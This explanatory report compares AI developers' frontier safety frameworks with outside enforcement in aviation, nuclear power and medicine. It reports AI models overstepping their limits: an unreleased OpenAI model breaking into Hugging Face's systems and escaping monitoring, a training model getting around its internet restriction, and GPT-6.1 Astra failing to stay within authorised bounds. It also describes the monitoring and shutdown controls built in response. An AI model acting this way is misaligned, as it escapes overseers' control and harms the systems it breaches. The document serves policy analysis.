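# Company AI risk frameworks and the outside enforcement used in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

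## Company risk frameworks and what outside enforcement means

A company risk framework, also called a frontier safety framework, is a document in which an AI developer describes which abilities of its models could lead to mass harm and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other large developers have published one. Each company writes its own framework, judges whether a model falls under it, and amends it when it sees fit.

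Outside enforcement here means that bodies the company does not control set or approve its limits, grant it permission to operate, inspect it for faults and penalize it for breaking the rules. Aircraft makers, reactor operators and drug companies work under this arrangement. A public authority sets or approves their limits, and it can fine them or withdraw their permission to operate if they break the rules.

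### Models, harms and thresholds

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The 2024 AI summit in Seoul also used a definition that changes over time, covering any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Lawmakers need something they can measure, so they have used the amount of computation that goes into training. S.B. 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Washington think tank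 CSIS, counts three models above California's threshold as of May 2026 and around fifteen between the two thresholds. These counts are based on outside estimates and are probably low, since developers rarely publish how much computation they used.

The frameworks leave everyday failures, such as wrong answers, mostly to other policies. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they most often cover three threats: cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with biological weapons. Many developers treat chemical weapons together with biological ones, and some add nuclear and radiological weapons. The usual worry is that a model's guidance would let someone with modest training, such as an undergraduate science degree, build a weapon they could not build alone.

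Automated research differs from the other dangers because a model doing research well does not in itself harm anyone. It is included because, as Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), all the other dangers could arrive very quickly if models took over the work of improving models.

Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot reliably stop it. Naver and xAI list this risk as loss of control, and Google DeepMind lists it as misalignment. Anthropic instead describes AI systems inside an AI company that tamper with the training or safety testing of their successors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority of frameworks also include other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

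A capability threshold is a described ability that, once a model reaches it, triggers safeguards under a company framework. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model: limits on who may use it, monitoring of what they do with it, and security against theft. OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for each danger it tracks, High and Critical. The Critical threshold for cyberattack appears in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and a model can cross it in either of two ways:

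- It finds flaws unknown to the software's makers ("zero-days"), of every severity and in many well-defended critical systems, and builds working attacks on them with no human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it plans a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carries it out from beginning to end.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold, whose description OpenAI had written itself. Astra was the first of its models to do so.

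A few weeks earlier, in July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An expert interviewed for Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) thought that on a plain reading the Critical threshold had already been met. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on that point. The wording is also open to interpretation, because a model must produce attacks "of all severity levels", and one weekend's break-in hardly settles whether it can. Under the framework, an outside expert's opinion has no effect on what OpenAI must do.

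Regulators in older industries often use risk thresholds, which cap the probability and severity of harm. One US benchmark for nuclear power is less than one case of reactor core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A capability threshold describes what a model can do but doesn't specify how likely that is to cause harm.

### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed company AI risk frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy defined levels of capability and set required protections for each, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready. OpenAI's framework followed in December 2023.

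At the Seoul summit, the practice of a few firms became an international pledge. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (21 May 2024) is the official record. Sixteen companies signed at the time and four joined later. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They also agreed, in the wording METR reproduced in an earlier edition of its comparison, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the text provides no penalty for choosing badly or publishing nothing.

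At the same summit, twenty-seven countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. If they had done so, companies would now have an outside standard. Two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found that thresholds were still fragmented and that companies had set them ad hoc and with little justification.

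The number of frameworks still more than doubled during 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). In December of that year, METR counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's undated *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories as having published none, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

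The twelve frameworks differ in the limits they set. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Some companies also revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's policy, for example, reached its ninth version in July 2026.

### Four questions about an airliner and a model

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found much the same division of labour in all four industries. Government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, firms have to show that they stay within it, and outside inspectors verify this at the start and again later. That division can be broken into four questions, and the answers for an airliner are quite different from those for a frontier model.

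A public aviation authority sets the limits an airliner must meet. In the United States, this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its airworthiness rules are legally binding standards (written technical or management requirements). Manufacturers lobby over the rules and help draft some of the technical detail, but no manufacturer can change them alone.

Developers of frontier models set their own risk limits. S.B. 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses but lets the developer choose them. The statute defines the catastrophe it is meant to prevent as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for one. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, goes a little further. Its signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including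 at least one that the model has not yet reached.

An airliner needs a licence, which is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The FAA certifies the design before that type of aircraft can enter service, and the airline needs its own certificate to carry passengers.

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a general licence to release a frontier model, so the developer's management decides after tests and internal reviews. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, has pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a wider scheme to give the government early access to models, but CSIS points out that it is voluntary. The government can still block access to a model. On 12 June 2026 it barred Anthropic from offering its Mythos model to foreigners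 on national security grounds, and it lifted the ban on 30 June, according to the AFP report in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The government imposed the ban through export controls, and a developer could not have applied in advance for a certificate settling whether it could offer the model to foreigners.

FAA inspectors examine an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and the airline that flies it. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's staff make some of the compliance findings on the FAA's behalf. After a serious accident, a separate public agency investigates.

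Developers run most of the tests on frontier models, and outsiders usually take part by agreement with the developer. Among the most contested points in recent bills has been whether to require a third-party audit, meaning an examination by an organisation outside the company. Earlier drafts of both the Californian law and New York's RAISE Act required developers to use outside evaluators, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois kept such a requirement in its recently approved S.B. 315. The EU code has a similar requirement but exempts models that resemble one already considered safe and developers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

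When a company breaches the rules, the aviation authority can ground a fleet, suspend a certificate or impose a fine, even if the company disputes the breach.

When a developer breaks a purely voluntary promise, the developer itself is the first to respond. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that it was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. In August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). California can now also fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of S.B. 53.

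### Where the law has entered

That last power is one reason frontier AI is no longer entirely self-governed. Behrens and Özcan described a field that relied mainly on self-governance and voluntary commitments, but they wrote before California acted. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed S.B. 53 on 29 September 2025, giving the United States its first enforceable rules for the most advanced models. The main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and a large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The duty to comply is the important one, because a developer that ignores its own framework may now be breaking Californian law, whereas in 2024 it faced embarrassment. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

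Lawmakers took much of this from the companies. CSIS traces how rules and corporate practice developed together between 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people advising on both. Bills that required much more than companies were already doing tended to fail, while modest ones that matched existing practice passed. The resulting laws are therefore strongest on procedure and publication. California enforces a limit that the company itself wrote, as if the FAA let each manufacturer draft its own airworthiness rules and then fined it for breaking them. This is a real constraint on companies that make firm promises, but it is much weaker when the promises are vague.

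A company's best-known risk framework may not be its legally binding one, so breaking a promise in the first would not necessarily breach the second. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI has both a Preparedness Framework and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose headings, such as "systemic risk acceptance determination", use the vocabulary of European regulation.

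The Future of Life Institute's ranking, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), says that five large developers expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute is an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, but its criticism fits the wording of the laws, which leave much of this to the developer.

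Enforcement in aviation is not purely external either, as delegated certification shows. The comparison therefore depends on how much of each of the four functions sits outside the company and whether the outsider can overrule the company. At least one developer wants the industry to have less discretion than it has now. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. Its reason is competition, since a company that pauses alone may let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

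## How a company framework leads to a release decision

No third party yet decides whether a developer's safety argument is good enough, so each company uses its own procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow steps in roughly the same order. The company describes a dangerous ability, tests whether a new model has it, and chooses safeguards if it does. Someone senior then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

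OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. Anthropic's policy took its present form in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was at version 3.0 when METR compared the industry's policies in December 2025.

### Wording the thresholds

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an area closely if it can describe a plausible path to such harm and measure a model's progress along that path. The harm must also be something older tools could not cause, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement.

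In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it makes a known kind of attack much easier, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because a model compared only with its immediate predecessor might never seem to add much danger. In self-improvement, one sign that a model is Critical is that OpenAI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

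Anthropic has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic training to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists who could design a new weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

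The fourth threshold, automated research, is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

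None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattack, so the ability that OpenAI later classed as Critical in Astra would not by itself cross any of them.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimum abilities the model would need. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The misuse levels include harmful manipulation, which the other two companies' thresholds leave out. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources leads to additional "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm normally means probability multiplied by severity, so this wording is closer to a risk threshold than the other two companies' wording.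 But it doesn't specify an amount of harm, and Google DeepMind has to estimate the harm itself.

### Testing the model and judging the results

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. The testers try to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. They use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at its highest settings and with the best available software for using tools and working in steps. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

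Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. OpenAI's top management, which wants to release the model, appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms.

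Anthropic relies on a written argument rather than tests fixed in advance. It says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, its specialists draft a Risk Report covering all the company's public models and some that it uses only internally. The report must set out the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

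This approach can keep up with new kinds of evidence, but it leaves a lot to judgement. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. It conceded in the same notice that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy did not strictly require one. This was a cautious choice, but one that Anthropic could make alone about its own product.

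METR lists Google DeepMind among the seven developers whose policies aim to test for a model's full abilities and the nine whose policies say when or how often to test. Google DeepMind, too, does the testing itself and decides what the results mean.

### Choosing safeguards and signing off

A model at OpenAI's High threshold needs safeguards before release and strong security while it is in development. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could happen, a measure against it, and evidence of how well that measure works.

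The framework separates the danger of malicious users from the danger of a model that causes harm on its own. To show that it has guarded against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands attempts to trick it, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model acting on its own, the company can argue, for instance, that the model reliably follows instructions or that its permissions are too narrow to allow serious harm.

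The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though no figure defines what counts as sufficient. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Management can also decide without the group, so the group cannot delay a release by withholding its advice. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, which is a real check on the chief executive, but the board is still part of the company.

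OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change publicly, keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's, and itself conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections, including automated filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, and payments to people who find ways around the filters. For the more advanced thresholds, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On automated research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even a leading state could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research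 projects and to keep and analyse records of all critical development work. It says it cannot guarantee the industry-wide standard on its own.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to approve the Risk Report and any development or release plans that depend on it. The report must explain why the models' benefits justify their risks, so the same two people weigh a danger to the public against benefits that include their company's own work.

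After approving the report, they share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

Anthropic's firm promises to delay a model apply only if the model crosses the automated-research threshold and either Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safety measures. The company may pause in other circumstances, but it hasn't promised to.

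Google DeepMind's policy has conditions for halting both development and deployment, according to METR. Google's management decides whether a model meets them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.0 (as of December 2025) |
| Areas with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
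| Basis for a finding | Automated tests with preset scores, then the Safety Advisory Group's judgement | Evidence and argument in a Risk Report | Tests for the model's full abilities |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust approval in one case | Google's management |

### The part outsiders play

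Under OpenAI's framework, outside organisations test a model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, which becomes part of its evidence.

Anthropic's rules for outside review are more detailed but rarely require one. A review is mandatory if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost all of the report. They can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details.

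Reviewers may publish their reviews too late to affect the release decision. The chief executive approves the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

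OpenAI has since gone further with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work with a company's internal models and records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it signed up four organisations in November 2026. However, researchers quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the access much narrower than OpenAI had promised.

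### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra. The framework allows for this kind of uncertainty by extending its extra protections to models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical. The company would test the model further and slow its development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. Up to this point, OpenAI itself had run the tests, interpreted the results and chosen whom to tell.

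The next step was to apply safeguards for the Critical level, but the framework had none. Version 2 gives examples of safeguards for High, but for Critical it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, so OpenAI had to work out the rules for a model it was already building.

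OpenAI described the first of these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the details. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Automated monitors now checked a model's internal activity at every step of its output, and OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious sign. After a serious alert, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false, and were expected to pause the work if they could not.

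The monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, so the framework was affecting what the company did.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt. Some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new standards, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. On a strict reading, "halt further development" prohibits the work that continued. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet placed Astra at Critical, or that the new standards were the safeguards the framework required. Nobody outside the company has the authority to decide which reading is correct.

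The Hugging Face break-in had already exposed a weakness in relying on a company's estimate of its own model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. When a company chooses safeguards based on how capable it finds a model to be, underestimating the model also means leaving out safeguards it needs.

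OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, after further testing. Under the first of the framework's two criteria for that level, the model's attacks must be "of all severity levels". OpenAI's announcement used looser wording, describing the discovery of unknown flaws and ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems". It may only have been simplifying for the public. Either way, OpenAI reached a conclusion that obliged it to spend more on safeguards and restrict its own product, which counts in favour of its good faith.

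OpenAI released the model two days later, first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reports stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. These measures match the arguments the framework allows against malicious users: refusal, monitoring and trusted access.

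The public learned of the designation two days before the release began. OpenAI had been preparing the safeguards since at least 7 August, so those two days don't show how carefully it worked. The framework doesn't provide for a waiting period in which outsiders could examine or contest such a finding.

Some of the evidence also came from OpenAI's tests of its own protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as believing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, based on tests it ran afterwards. OpenAI also admitted that the limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own weaknesses.

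Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so withholding Astra's best cyber functions probably cost it money. The prospect of that revenue will also give OpenAI a reason to widen access later, and OpenAI will decide when that is safe.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A few weeks later, OpenAI's internal process did stop a release. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

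OpenAI gave up a planned launch without a public order from any regulator, which is good evidence that company frameworks are not only for show. The reported reason was the model's behaviour, whereas OpenAI had classed the first Astra as Critical because of its abilities. Under the framework, following instructions is one of the safeguards against a model causing harm on its own, and OpenAI could no longer argue convincingly that this model followed them.

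GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to meet OpenAI's standard is limited evidence that the same process would stop the next product. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests, and can decide when the model has improved enough. If it reversed its decision under commercial pressure, its board could object, but OpenAI would not need permission from any outside body.

OpenAI has also added reviews earlier in a model's life. A model must now pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before public release. During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. After a model in training got around that restriction on 20 September, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. OpenAI has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's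 output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

It is less clear who judges these reviews. Version 2 of the framework has the Safety Advisory Group assess every release the framework covers. In November, however, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That wording leaves it unclear which decisions the group reviews.

### The rewritten framework

OpenAI announced in August that it would update the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together, but it appears not to have published a new version by 18 November. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". That post is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called them a goal it was building towards.

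The latest Preparedness Framework that OpenAI appears to have made public still has no safeguards for Critical, although the company set out new rules on monitoring, isolation and staged review in posts between August and November. Its separate document for Californian and European law doesn't obviously supply the missing safeguards. When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

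## How companies have kept and changed their own rules

OpenAI never specified safeguards for its Critical level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in all twelve published frameworks. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

### Scoring the frameworks

The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria from an earlier paper, which combined risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer practice in AI. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths. Another is whether it promises to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

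Marks run from 0%, for a framework that never mentions the topic, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher marked most of the criteria and a second marked those on governance. Two more then checked that the marks were consistent. The marks are based only on the frameworks, so they don't change if a company does more than it promises or breaks its promises.

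Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Group of criteria (each a quarter of the total) | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
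|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies received some of their lowest marks on searching for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Nine scored zero, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework set up a team effort to find new categories of risk, but its current one has no such commitment. The median mark for protections against loss of control was 6%. No company gave a figure for how well its safeguards must work, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. All twelve scored zero on non-interference with outside testers.

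SaferAI had an interest in some of these results. Three of the study's six authors also wrote the paper that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which finished third, ahead of two much larger developers. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they published the quotations and reasoning behind every mark so that others can check them. The conflict also affects the 54% figure, because the "best existing commitments" include G42's on outside audits and a management risk committee, which received the highest marks.

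The rankings also depend on the method, so a difference of a few points between two companies doesn't mean much. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta a point ahead. SaferAI explains that it counted only explicit commitments, and Google DeepMind's framework has more discretionary wording.

### Whether the bar is fair

Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, while Anthropic published the first AI framework in 2023. Judging AI frameworks by the standards of these older industries may seem unfair, and Stelling and colleagues partly agree. They call their criteria for scoring the frameworks aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

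The objection is strongest for risk analysis, because methods may not yet exist for setting a limit on the yearly probability of a catastrophe and showing that a model stays under it. Even the best commitments from all twelve companies add up to only 39% in this area.

Youth is a much weaker explanation for gaps in governance. A company with lawyers, accountants and a board can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without any new science, and banks have long done both. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

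However, companies outside the leading five have the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may find it easy to promise measures that their less capable models will seldom require. The 54% figure shows that companies are willing to make such commitments in writing, but not that a leading developer could carry them all out.

The researchers also argue that AI companies may need to be more cautious than older industries were at the same age. An airline crash is terrible, but its damage is limited and engineers can learn from it, whereas some AI accidents might be global or irreversible. This is a good reason to want a high standard, although the methods are still missing.

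The comparison is also uneven because an aircraft maker's internal policy doesn't have to set how much risk is acceptable. The aviation authority's rules do that. An AI company's framework has to serve as both the internal policy and the rules on acceptable risk. The scores are useful for finding which commitments are missing, but a score of 34% doesn't measure how close a company is to being safe.

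### Grading what companies do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as written policy. For the July edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety tests, treatment of whistleblowers and positions on regulation. They worked from public evidence up to 3 June and answers to a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

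Anthropic got a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks alone was higher, a B-. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

These grades are more subjective than SaferAI's marks. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and one reviewer leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A company also gets credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire, which is some evidence of openness but little evidence about its models. Still, the two studies use different methods and both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, with scores well below the maximum.

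Companies' earlier commitments to the White House offer a more direct test of whether they do what they say. Sixteen companies made these voluntary commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had published about its compliance. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored highest, each with at least 66%.

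Companies that signed in the first group generally scored higher than those that signed later. Having more time to publish evidence may not fully explain this, because the first two groups both had over 15 months. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done without making any promise.

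### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

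Anthropic made the most prominent change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's protections kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

The old pledge always had an exception. GovAI found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised that in that case it would press the US government for regulation. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and GovAI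 faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

In explaining the 2026 change, Anthropic said its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

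Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some protections it might need were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

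Anthropic's main argument was that if one company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research, so its pause could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

A lot depends on whether the pause would have influenced anyone else. GovAI thinks it might have, because a leading developer that gave up revenue over the danger of its own model would have sent a credible warning that governments might have acted on. If nobody had reacted, Anthropic's prediction looks more plausible. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 is weak evidence either way, because a company can make up two weeks much more easily than a year.

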